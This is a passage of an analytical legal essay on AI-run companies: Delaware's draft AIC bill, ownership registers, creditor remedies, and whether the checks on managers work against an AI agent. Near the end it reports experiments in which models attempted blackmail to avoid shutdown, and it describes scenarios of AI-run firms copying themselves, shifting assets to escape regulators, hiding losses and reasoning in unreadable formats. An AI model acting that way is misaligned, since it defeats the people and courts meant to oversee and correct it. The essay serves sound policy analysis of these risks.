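American creditors can force an LLC into bankruptcy if it is generally not paying its debts as they fall due. If the LLC has fewer than twelve eligible creditors, one creditor with an undisputed, unsecured claim of at least $21,050 can do this alone. With twelve or more, three must join, and their claims must add up to at least that amount. The server company could qualify if the LLC had no genuine grounds to dispute the bill. Lena probably could not qualify until she had won her case, because the LLC could dispute her claim. In a liquidation,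 the trustee takes over the LLC's property, including any right it had to sue the people who mismanaged it.

The process is similar in the Cayman Islands. A creditor owed more than 100 Cayman dollars can serve a formal demand on a company. If the company does not pay within three weeks, the court can treat it as insolvent and appoint a liquidator. A creditor can also use this process against a foundation company that has no members.

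| Power | Attorney general, for a charity | Creditor with an unpaid judgment | Trustee in a US liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Can investigate and demand records | Can ask about the entity's assets | Takes over the records |
| Sue the managers | Yes, for breach of duty | Not on a Delaware LLC's behalf | Yes, on the entity's behalf |
| Remove them | Asks a court | Only through a receiver or bankruptcy | Takes control from them |
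| Recover property | Asks a court to return it to the charity | Can challenge transfers that cheated creditors | Can do so for all creditors |
| End the entity | Asks a court to dissolve it | Can petition for bankruptcy | Sells the assets; the empty company may remain |

A bankruptcy trustee comes closer than any other private outsider to having all five powers, but uses them for the creditors. If a cryptocurrency trader offered the best price for Maya's agent, the trustee would ordinarily accept it, even though Maya had founded the business to translate manuals. The trustee also gets involved only after the business has stopped paying its debts, so would never act against a profitable agent that had abandoned its purpose.

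Delaware's Court of Chancery sometimes acts for people who are neither members nor ordinary creditors. In *In re Carlisle Etcetera* (2015), it held that it could dissolve an LLC on grounds of fairness at the request of an investor who had an economic interest but was not a member. The judge reasoned that the court keeps some power over an LLC because an LLC exists only with the state's permission. The investor had a large stake in a deadlocked business, and nothing in the decision suggests that a concerned neighbour could also seek dissolution.

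A receiver or trustee needs access to the bank account and the servers to take control in practice. The agent may ignore a court order, but the bank and the hosting company are legal persons with assets and employees, and a judge can punish them for disobeying.

### Registered agents

Every Delaware LLC must have a registered agent in the state, often a company that represents thousands of others. The LLC must give the registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human authorised to receive the lawsuits and letters it forwards. This contact can be a member, manager, officer, employee or anyone else the LLC designates. Even a memberless LLC would therefore need a human contact, though that person might only forward letters to the AI.

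A registered agent can also resign, for example because the LLC has not named a current contact. If the LLC does not appoint a replacement within thirty days after the agent files its resignation, the state cancels the LLC's certificate of formation, and no one has to prove wrongdoing. A registered agent could therefore end an LLC faster than the attorney general could. But the agent loses a fee when it gives up a client, and an AI system could hire a replacement the same day.

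### Banks, and a "beneficial owner" where no one benefits

Laws against money laundering require banks to know who is behind an account. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use these rules as a model for tracing an AI system's actions to the humans responsible for it. In their view, a court must be able to identify the person in charge before it can decide whether to hold that person liable.

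The rules require a bank to identify a customer's "beneficial owner", who, despite the name, need not benefit from the entity or own any of it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines beneficial owners as the humans who ultimately own or control a customer. For a company, the bank looks first for someone with a controlling ownership interest, then for someone who exercises control in another way. If it finds neither, it must identify the human who is the senior managing official. For a trust, it must identify the settlor, the trustees, any protector, the beneficiaries and anyone else who has ultimate control. A protector has powers over the trustees, so a bank would probably treat an enforcer such as Oscar in the same way.

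American banks apply a shorter test to most companies. They must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. A memberless LLC would have no such owners, but it would still need to name a human with that responsibility.

Maya could open the account while she was still the manager and leave afterwards. The bank would then have the name of a person who no longer controlled anything, and it might not find out until it next reviewed the account. It could then demand a new name, freeze payments or close the account. But the bank would be protecting itself from penalties and fraud, and would not care whether the agent was translating manuals or lawfully trading cryptocurrency.

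### Ownership registers

A government register would let investigators find these people without first discovering where an entity banks. The United States nearly had one under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021. The Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Beneficial owners included anyone who exercised "substantial control", so a company could not avoid reporting just because nobody owned 25% of it.

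In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. The Treasury wanted to spare small businesses the paperwork, but the exemption also covers a Delaware LLC run by software. An investigator would have to look for Maya's name in the records of the bank, the IRS or the registered agent.

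The Cayman Islands now require more ownership disclosure than the United States does. Their Beneficial Ownership Transparency Act took effect in July 2024 and covers foundation companies as well as ordinary ones. A licensed local firm normally keeps each company's register and sends the information to the government. The register must list the individuals who own or control at least 25% of the shares or votes, or who have ultimate control by other means. If no one meets these criteria, the register must name a senior managing official, such as a director.

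If Maya's foundation company had no members and the agent made every decision, the register would probably name the director who signed whatever the agent decided. As in the Marshall Islands, the authorities would have someone to question, but nobody would have a new duty to supervise the agent. If she had used a STAR trust instead, the trust would have no entry in the register because it is not a legal person. The company whose shares Harbour held would have an entry, which should lead the authorities to Harbour.

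The public cannot freely search the Cayman register. Since 2025, journalists, academic researchers, anti-corruption groups and people doing business with a company have been able to apply for limited details, but they must show a legitimate interest connected with fighting money laundering, terrorist financing or related crimes. A journalist investigating whether the agent was laundering money might qualify, but Lena, who only wants to know whom to sue for her burns, probably would not.

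## What do laws written for AI-run companies put in the owner's place?

Lena could more easily learn whom to sue if Maya's business were an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal form Delaware is considering. Every AIC would need a member, whose name would be on the public record. The member would hold all five powers and have to keep the company funded. But the member could be another legal entity, and the draft bill does not require that entity to have an owner.

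The draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and has two parts. One would create the AIC, which could have any lawful purpose except banking. The other would create a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which a state committee would choose who may test the new form and could exempt them from particular state rules.

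### One member and one AI manager

An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business, but the member would choose the agent and could change its training. The member could also read any company record, sue in the company's name and dissolve the company at any time. In return, the member would owe the company duties of loyalty and care. The Next Web describes the AIC as an entity "with no human in charge", which is true only of its daily business.

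The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action it took. If the company lost its agent, perhaps because a developer withdrew the underlying model, the member would have to run the business and designate a new agent within thirty days. A court could dissolve a company that had no agent for longer than that, so Maya could not simply take over the translation business and keep the AIC.

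An AIC could have only one member, either an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But during the trial, only entities organised in Delaware could apply, and the successful applicant would become the member. Maya would therefore have to form an entity such as Maya Holdings LLC to be the AIC's member in her place.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Suppose Maya's agent tells a manufacturer that an engineer has checked a translation when no engineer has seen it. To prove fraud, the manufacturer would ordinarily have to show that the company knew the statement was false, and the company might reply that software does not know anything.

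The draft would make that reply much weaker. A court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee. If the agent's logs showed that no engineer had taken part, the manufacturer would have most of what it needs to prove its case.

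The presumption about knowledge may be too broad, because a capable model can derive an enormous number of facts it has never had reason to consider. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption.

The presumption about intent has a gap because it covers acts that the agent directs "another person" to take, but the draft counts an AI agent as a person only when it is the manager. Arbel and colleagues, who propose a similar company owned by humans and run by AIs, imagine a household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults agents built on other models. If Maya's agent had left the manufacturer's question to such a helper, a judge would have to decide whether the helper was part of the manager.

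Neither presumption applies to the member. To make Maya Holdings pay, the manufacturer would have to prove separately what Maya Holdings knew or should have known.

### The capital test

Outsiders' main protection would be a rule that the company must be "adequately capitalized". It would have to be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its kind of business, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets would also have to exceed its total liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

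Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and Maya's AIC has assets of $500,000 and liabilities of $350,000. A customer then threatens to sue for $80,000 over a faulty translation. The test includes contingent liabilities like this one, which depend on an uncertain event.

| | Before the claim | Claim counted in full | Claim counted at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | $350,000 | $430,000 | $370,000 |
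| Liabilities plus the minimum | $450,000 | $530,000 | $470,000 |
| Assets | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Result | Passes by $50,000 | Fails by $30,000 | Passes by $30,000 |

The last column is there because the definition gives no method for valuing a contingent claim. An accountant who thought the customer had a one-in-four chance of winning might count only $20,000. Under that approach, the company would fail only if the customer's chance of winning were at least 62.5%. The agent would probably prepare the accounts, so the result could depend on its own estimate of how badly it had translated.

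A company with plenty of assets could also fail for lack of cash. If only $60,000 of the $500,000 were in cash or safe securities, Maya's AIC would fail even before the customer complained. Money in an account pledged to a lender does not count.

### What the member could lose

The usual liability shield would still apply if the company failed the test, so the member would not automatically have to pay its debts. The draft adds that, while the company is adequately capitalized, a claimant cannot make the member pay solely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. The member loses this added protection for anything the company does while it fails the test. The customer with the $80,000 claim would probably not benefit, because the company had enough capital when the agent made the mistake. Someone harmed by a later mistake could use the argument but would still have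 to prove it.

The member would also owe the company the missing capital, in this case slightly more than $30,000, and any creditor could enforce that obligation on the company's behalf. This is a limited improvement on the rule in *Bax*, because the draft reserves all other claims in the company's name to the member.

Taken literally, the duty to add capital could abolish the member's limited liability. If Lena won $2 million for her burns, the company's liabilities would rise from $350,000 to $2.35 million, and the member would have to add more than $1.95 million to bring the company back above the threshold. Lena could then sue, as a creditor, to make the member add the money. But under another section, a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which rule prevailed.

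Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended. The conflict over contributions is one good reason to doubt it. If judges applied the duty literally, an AIC's owner would be worse off than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and few businesses would choose the form. If they gave priority to the liability shield, Lena could collect only what the company had.

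Even with a favourable ruling, Lena could recover no more than the member's own assets. Maya Holdings would have to prove that it was adequately capitalized when it applied, but the draft does not clearly require it to stay that way. If it had since paid its money out to Maya, Lena might have to challenge those payments as well.

Two exceptions would apply however much capital the company had. A member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as willful even if the person committing it only should have known it was unlawful. A member would also be liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

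The exception about purpose gives the owner an unusually strong reason to watch the software. If the agent stopped translating and lost $600,000 on cryptocurrency, an unpaid supplier could argue that Maya Holdings had allowed it. Maya Holdings could hardly claim it had no way of knowing, because it could read the agent's signed records at any time. It could protect itself by amending the stated purpose to include trading, although during the trial the state could still object that trading was outside the approved application. Nobody could make the company continue translating, because the stated purpose only limits what it may do.

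### Ending the company

An AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, with no 90-day period to find a replacement. Its operating agreement could not change this, so the argument for a memberless LLC would not work for an AIC. A member would automatically lose its status if it died, dissolved or went bankrupt, so a profitable AIC could dissolve because its only member had gone bankrupt.

The software might keep running. The last member's legal representative "may" wind up the company but does not have to, and the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver for good cause. Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent, but that is little help if everyone with the password has left.

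A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general could also ask the court to dissolve the company. The grounds include having too little capital, breaking the law and acting outside the stated purpose. An unpaid supplier could therefore complain to the court that the business had abandoned translation, which a creditor of an ordinary LLC generally cannot do. The court could order something less drastic than dissolution, such as an end to the cryptocurrency trading.

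During the trial, the Secretary of State would administer the sandbox and could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved without going to court. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the rules or was about to. The participant could appeal only to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs.

| Power | Member | Creditor | Secretary of State, during the trial |
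|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Can see any company record | No special right | Can inspect the participant's records |
| Sue the managers | Can sue in the company's name, but not the software | No | No |
| Remove them | Designates a different agent | Can ask the court for a remedy | Can suspend the test |
| Recover property | Sues in the company's name | Can make the member add missing capital | Can ask the court for a remedy |
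| End the entity | Decides to dissolve it | Can petition the court | Can petition the court or order dissolution |

The member's powers are of little use when the member is the wrongdoer. If Maya Holdings knowingly withdrew money that the company needed to pass the capital test, it would owe that money to the company, but only Maya Holdings could sue in the company's name. A creditor could avoid this problem by enforcing the duty to add capital. A trustee in bankruptcy might also be able to bring the company's claim under federal law.

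Creditors would have trouble using these rights because they could not inspect the accounts. The server company would know that its $40,000 bill was unpaid, but not whether the AIC had $60,000 or $600,000 in the bank.

### Could the member itself have no owner?

The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest circular arrangement. But North, one of the two LLCs that own each other, could be the AIC's member. If the agent controlled North, South and the AIC, it would be responsible for supervising itself, adding capital when its own mistakes required it, and deciding whether to sue.

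A statutory trust might have the same result. Unlike an ordinary trust, this Delaware form is a separate legal entity. The state's statute allows trustees to hold property for the trust's beneficial owners "or as otherwise provided in the governing instrument", which leaves room to argue that the trust could serve a purpose instead. An ordinary purpose trust could also own the LLC that owned the AIC. This would put a trustee and an enforcer above the AIC's member, with all the weaknesses that Delaware's section 3556 permits. A memberless LLC would be the least reliable choice, because if a court held that it had dissolved, the AIC would lose its member and dissolve too.

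The sandbox committee could refuse all these arrangements. Applicants must name a human contact and disclose any criminal convictions or regulatory action involving their key personnel, and the committee can add further requirements. But the committee would see only the ownership at the time of the application. Selling the AIC itself requires a public filing that names the new member. If Maya instead transferred Maya Holdings to South, Maya Holdings would still be the AIC's member, and the AIC's public filing would not change.

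The draft keeps some humans involved. The company's registered agent must hold contact details for a "member representative", a human the member designates to act for it. Anyone who accepts this role accepts the authority of Delaware's courts in civil cases about the company. The registered agent must have a human officer at a staffed office and serve more than fifty entities that are not AICs, so a group of AI-run companies could not simply receive one another's lawsuits. But the draft requires neither the representative nor the registered agent to supervise the software.

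The gap would matter more if the AIC became a permanent legal form, because the committee would no longer screen applicants. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the sandbox into the state's general law if the trial goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. Wyoming dissolves a DAO company that no human controls, and applying a similar rule to the AIC's member would close most of the gap.

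### Confidential records and the people left out

The draft would also exempt participants' submissions to the sandbox officials, including periodic reports on how the tests are going, from Delaware's public-records law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this as a large unresolved question about transparency. Officials could share the reports with other agencies, and a court case brought by law enforcement could make them public, but a journalist or competitor could not demand them.

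A claimant could still seek evidence from the company during a lawsuit, if the company lasted that long. Participants have to keep their records for only two years after the test ends, but claimants could bring some claims against a dissolved AIC up to three years after it published notice of its dissolution.

Those who do business with an AIC would know more, because the company would first have to tell them who its member is, when the test will end and how to complain. But the draft defines these "counterparties" as entities, a term that excludes individuals, and lets participants test their products only with counterparties. Read literally, the draft would let Maya's AIC translate for a manufacturer but not for a private customer. Lena, who bought the pressure cooker from a shop, would receive no warning that an AI-run company had translated the manual.

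### The case for the bill, and the critics

The proposal's sponsors argue that AI-run businesses will exist whatever legislators do. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) say that a ban would push these businesses offshore and onto anonymous networks, while a recognised legal form would give claimants "a defined target" and make the agent's conduct traceable. John Nay co-wrote the *Science* article on interspecific law and runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership with Delaware to develop the framework.

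An ordinary LLC already gives claimants a defendant, so the case for the AIC depends on its extra duties to keep records, hold capital and follow a stated purpose. These duties could make an AI-run business safer to deal with. But the form is optional, and a founder who considered them burdensome could put the same agent in charge of an ordinary LLC. The bill's principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part would be the liability shield. Asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he conceded "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do that in practice.

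Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the bill's liability shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Lipton, by contrast, doubts that the bill would protect owners as intended. Both objections are reasonable because the draft provides limited liability in one section and requires unlimited contributions in another.

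On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. He warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

The question about industry is fair, because the Secretary of State would run the programme and has also promoted it alongside Nay, pointing to the fees it could bring in. The Secretary would also chair the programme's committee and set the minimum capital. Each AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year. Taxes and fees on companies already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, so the state has a financial reason to make the form attractive, as LoPucki would expect. The attorney general and the state's chief justice would also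 sit on the committee, which provides some independence. However, the chief justice's court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, where disputes about AICs would begin.

The plan is behind schedule. Delaware News, the state's official news service, had announced that Delaware's AI Commission would draft legislation by January 2026. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly and that legislators expected to consider it in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax. If it passed, the sandbox would last thirty months, and the whole act would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

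### Argentina's human office-holders

Argentina's bill on "automated" companies and DAOs would still require a human representative, a promoter and a compliance officer. In ordinary usage, a representative deals with outsiders on the company's behalf, a promoter sets the company up, and a compliance officer checks that it obeys the law.

People in these roles could help Lena find the company and give the authorities someone to question. But a compliance officer can do the job perfectly while the agent lawfully trades cryptocurrency instead of translating, and a promoter may have no reason to stay interested once the company exists. Delaware's approach is stronger on this point if the member has money and is controlled by someone independent of the software.

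### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

These laws change little for Maya's agent, which could not own the business or sue anyway. She can still put it in charge of an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person. Utah's DAO law, which allows software to carry out a group's decisions, took effect in the same year as the state's ban on legal personhood for AI. A Utah court could probably hear a case against a Delaware AIC without recognising its AI manager as a person, because the AIC itself is the legal person.

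A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The ban would apply directly to a business that gave its software one of those titles, as some reports suggest Aineko LLC did with Manfred. It would be harder to apply to a company whose human manager signed whatever the agent recommended. The owners could at least sue that manager, but the software would still be making the decisions.

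## Which of these checks still work when the manager is an AI?

Lawmakers and judges developed the five powers for use against human managers. A human manager can answer questions in court, owns property that a claimant can seize, stops giving orders once dismissed, and can go to prison, but little of this is true of an AI agent.

The powers still work against the entity's property and any human or company that holds a legal office in it. They work against the software only if someone else has the passwords, the wallet keys and a copy of the records.

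### Reading the agent's records

A human director who loses $600,000 on cryptocurrency may forget what happened, lie about it or shred the evidence. Maya's agent could record every message and payment, as the Delaware draft would require of an AIC's agent, but the records might be too long to read. If the agent recorded 20,000 actions a day and Oscar, the retired accountant Maya has appointed as enforcer, needed thirty seconds to check each one, a single day's records would take him about 167 hours.

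Oscar could read a random sample of 200 entries in under two hours. If the agent had made one forbidden trade that day, he would have a 1% chance of seeing it. If it had made twenty, he would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. He would do better to start with the bank statement, where a payment of $600,000 is hard to miss. The length of the records is a bigger obstacle when he needs to know why the agent did something, for example whether it knew that a statement to a customer was false.

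Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that people in court must be able to read an AI's decisions. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports Hoel and Aguirre's warning that the intentions of a machine corporation, or M-corp, their term for a company run entirely by AI, would be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read, which researchers call neuralese. Hoel and Aguirre want to ban reasoning that people cannot read.

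A readable log can still mislead, because the explanation a model writes may not match the process that produced its decision. But investigators can test an agent in a way they cannot test a human director, by running it again on the same inputs, checking whether it makes the same trade, and then changing one input at a time to find out why.

This works only if someone has kept the exact model, its instructions and its memory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, points out that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. By the time Oscar reached court, the version that bought the cryptocurrency might no longer exist. Regulation only partly fills this gap. European investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records. American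 bank supervisors replaced their guidance on such models in April 2026, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Suing someone other than the software

When a company sues a dishonest director, the director pays from their own savings, but an AI agent has no savings. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers a self-driving car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any accident, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

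*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal to grant AI systems legal personality so that victims have a legal person to claim from when they cannot trace the harm to a particular human's fault. An ordinary company already provides one, and it can also hold money and insurance.

Lena's claim for her burns against Maya's company is therefore as strong as if a human ran the business. A claim on the company's behalf against its manager is different, because it needs a defendant other than the agent. If Harbour, the trust company, supplied the director who signed whatever the agent decided, Oscar could sue Harbour for failing to supervise the agent. In a memberless LLC, there might be nobody to sue. The AIC's presumptions of knowledge and intent would make fault easier to prove, and AB 316 removes a defence, but neither supplies a defendant who could pay.

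### Recovering money from a wallet

Courts usually rely on banks to carry out orders to return money, and a bank can do this whether a human or an AI made the payments. With cryptocurrency, a court's reach depends largely on who has the private key. If an exchange keeps the AI's coins, a judge can order the exchange to hand them over. The issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. But if the AI holds bitcoin and only the AI has the key, no company can move the money.

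A receiver could seize the server and look for the key, but if the hosting company wiped the server first, the money could be lost for good.

Maya could avoid this by using a wallet that needs any two of three keys, with one key each for the agent, Oscar and Harbour. The agent could not spend the money alone, and Oscar and Harbour could recover it without the agent. They could also steal it together, as they could with any property they jointly controlled. A human would have to approve every payment, which is impractical for thousands of small purchases, so Maya might let the agent control $5,000 alone and keep the rest in the shared wallet. At most $5,000 could then become unrecoverable this way.

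*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a broader rule. A machine that can act beyond limits fixed in advance may act only if someone already has a working means of controlling it or recovering from its actions. The rule exempts programs with unchangeable code, because people can work out beforehand how much harm they could do and provide for it. Maya's agent would not qualify, since nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI model might do.

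### Replacing a model

A dismissed director takes their memories and habits with them, but replacing one part of an AI agent may leave the problem in another. An agent's behaviour depends on several parts, including its underlying model, its instructions, its stored memory and any subordinate agents it has created. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns that an agent's memory of earlier sessions can influence its later orders, and can become corrupted without triggering a firm's risk controls. If the agent's notes described cryptocurrency as the best use of spare cash, a new model that read them might continue trading. If Maya deleted the notes but kept the old model, that model might reach the same conclusion again.

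When a supplier updates the model, the company may also, in effect, get a new manager that nobody chose.

In some ways an agent is easier to remove than a person. It has no notice period or claim for unfair dismissal, and Oscar could suspend it for an afternoon, examine it and restart it. But he would need control of the server account, the bank login and the wallet, because a formal resolution dismissing the agent achieves nothing if the agent has the only administrator password. He should also not have to rely on the agent to remove itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

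A court can sometimes also bar a bad director from directing other companies, for up to fifteen years in Britain. Banning the model behind Maya's agent would penalise every honest business that used the same model. If the court banned only her agent, someone could easily evade the ban by giving a copy a different name and putting it in charge of another company.

### Closing the entity and stopping the software

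Dissolution ends the company as a legal person. Human managers generally then stop trading, partly because they may become personally liable for contracts they make in the name of a company that no longer exists. An AI manager can keep operating for as long as someone pays for its servers, and it could pay for them itself if it held cryptocurrency.

Outsiders could then be worse off, because if the agent went on selling translations after the dissolution, its new customers would have no company to sue. A liquidator should therefore secure the accounts and keys, copy the records and stop the agent before the company ceases to exist.

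The table sets out how much of each power remains.

| Power | Carries over | Carries over on a condition | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Bank statements and public filings | Activity logs, if someone keeps them and has the means to search them | Questioning the manager under threat of punishment for lying |
| Sue the managers | Claims against a human or company acting as trustee or director | Claims against the founder or AI supplier, if the claimant proves fault | Claims against the software |
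| Remove them | The legal right to choose another manager | Removal in practice, if someone else controls the passwords, model and memory | Keeping the same software out of other companies |
| Recover property | Equipment, and money held by banks and exchanges | Cryptocurrency, if humans have enough of the keys | Cryptocurrency if only the software has the key |
| End the entity | Ending the legal person | Stopping the software, if someone can switch it off | Stopping copies that other companies run |

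### Prison, fines and bankruptcy

These powers also work as threats, because a director who expects to be sued or jailed for fraud has a reason not to commit it. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying that "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." His proposal started a public dispute over whether threats would work on a company with no humans in charge.

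The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI cannot go to prison and so might behave recklessly. He also worried that AI would be particularly good at finding loopholes, and compared AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company, which conquered territory in Asia.

Milei replied in the Office of the President of Argentina's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if these businesses are unusually risky, it matters even more that victims can identify assets to claim, which a company makes possible. AI-run companies would face the same penalties as others. Milei also saw a tension in Harari's argument. Harari had described bankruptcy as the equivalent of death for an AI, which would do everything it could to avoid it. If so, Milei argued, an AI would have more to lose than an executive facing prison and should be more cautious. As for the Dutch East India Company, the state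 had given it military and treaty-making powers that an ordinary company does not have.

Hoel and Aguirre, like LoPucki, think copying would defeat these penalties. In a scenario Markovic describes, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. An M-corp could break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, whereas human managers would also consider the risk of prison.

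A calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose Maya's company could make $300,000 from a fraud and send the proceeds out of a court's reach, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If a court could seize only $200,000 from the company, its expected loss is a quarter of that, or $50,000, so the fraud is profitable however large the official fine.

Suppose the company also expects future profits worth $1.5 million from honest translation, and getting caught would end the business. The expected loss rises to a quarter of $1.7 million, or $425,000, and the fraud no longer pays. This is the deterrent Milei has in mind. But if the agent could move its software and customers to a sister company before the judgment, it would keep most of those future profits, and the expected loss would fall back towards $50,000.

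Milei's argument is therefore more convincing for a business that is hard to move, such as one that depends on a banking licence or a factory, than for an online translation service, which could move in a day.

The comparison between bankruptcy and death also assumes that the agent's survival depends on the company's, but the agent could continue elsewhere after the company went bankrupt. An agent that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also hide losses from Oscar. Once a company owes more than it owns, a reckless bet could rescue it, while the creditors would bear most of any further loss.

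A prison sentence, unlike a debt, cannot be left behind in an empty company. Blycha and colleagues argue that corporate responsibility ultimately depends on identifiable humans, who suffer consequences when the company breaks the law. Punishment cannot affect software in the same way, because software has no body or feelings. But prison is much less useful if the person jailed had no control over the organisation. As *machine organizations*, a LessWrong post, points out, jailing someone who is an officer only on paper does not change how the organisation works. The prospect of jail might still make people refuse such a role, or insist on the power to stop the software before accepting it.

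Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to name a human who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also make the developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm, and they suggest using international money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks. According to Markovic, they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

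Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that Argentina's bill is stricter than Milei's original proposal, because the human promoter it requires would have unlimited liability. If that liability covers debts the company incurs later, the promoter would have a strong reason to keep watching the agent, and the agent could not remove the risk by forming a sister company. A promoter with no money would have much less to lose.

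Milei and the Future of Life Institute are both advocates. Milei wants to attract these companies, while the Institute's *Should AIs be people too* calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea". The article notes that Milei acknowledges real risks in letting AIs use independent judgement in unpredictable environments. They disagree mostly about how future companies would behave, and neither side has a record of ownerless AI-run companies to test its predictions against.

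### The A-corp

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whom Hoel and Aguirre cite, think that some legal rights for AI would make people safer. They argue in the *Virginia Law Review* (2026) that if AIs could make contracts, hold property and bring claims for injury, humans and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both. Each side would then lose future gains if it turned on the other.

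Together with Yonathan Arbel, they have designed a company around a similar idea, called an Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AIs would run it. The design addresses two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting each AI action to a human, and "thick" identity means telling AIs apart so that a penalty falls on the one that did wrong. They think the law needs both, because owners cannot control everything their agents do, and an agent may break the law without telling anyone.

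Thin identity would work through a digital certificate. If Maya owned an A-corp, she would give its unique certificate to the managing agent. That agent could let a subordinate agent spend up to $500, only on dictionaries. A supplier could check the certificate before accepting the order, and anyone could trace the order through the company to Maya. A court could hold her responsible for harm she could reasonably have prevented.

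Requiring a certificate works better for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks one, but a person whose computer the agent breaks into cannot refuse the break-in. Under the proposal, an A-corp that has not used its certificate has, "as far as law is concerned, done nothing". An agent could therefore protect the company's money by not using the certificate, unless a separate rule made the company liable for uncertified harm.

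Thick identity is harder, because one task may involve dozens of copies and several different models. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to sort themselves into stable groups, rather than asking a court to decide which of them count as a single agent. Their argument starts from what they call the resource constraint thesis, which is that an AI needs money, energy and above all computing power, whatever its goal. A-corps would hold these resources.

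The managing AI would therefore be careful about sharing control. A subordinate with different goals could spend the company's money on those goals, or commit an offence that the company would have to pay for. The manager would audit its subordinates and give important permissions only to AIs that shared its goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and eventually close. The survivors should each pursue a coherent set of goals. A fine would make those goals harder to achieve, so their managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it for its own sake.

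The argument depends on AIs being unable to get what they need elsewhere. An agent with stolen computing power or a private cryptocurrency wallet would have less reason to protect an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. Those mandates would have to cover agents running in countries without such a law.

The managing AI must also be able to judge which other AIs share its goals. Human developers cannot yet do this reliably, and Arbel and colleagues themselves describe alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, as unsolved. They expect competition to eliminate companies that make too many mistakes, but a company can do a lot of damage before it runs out of money.

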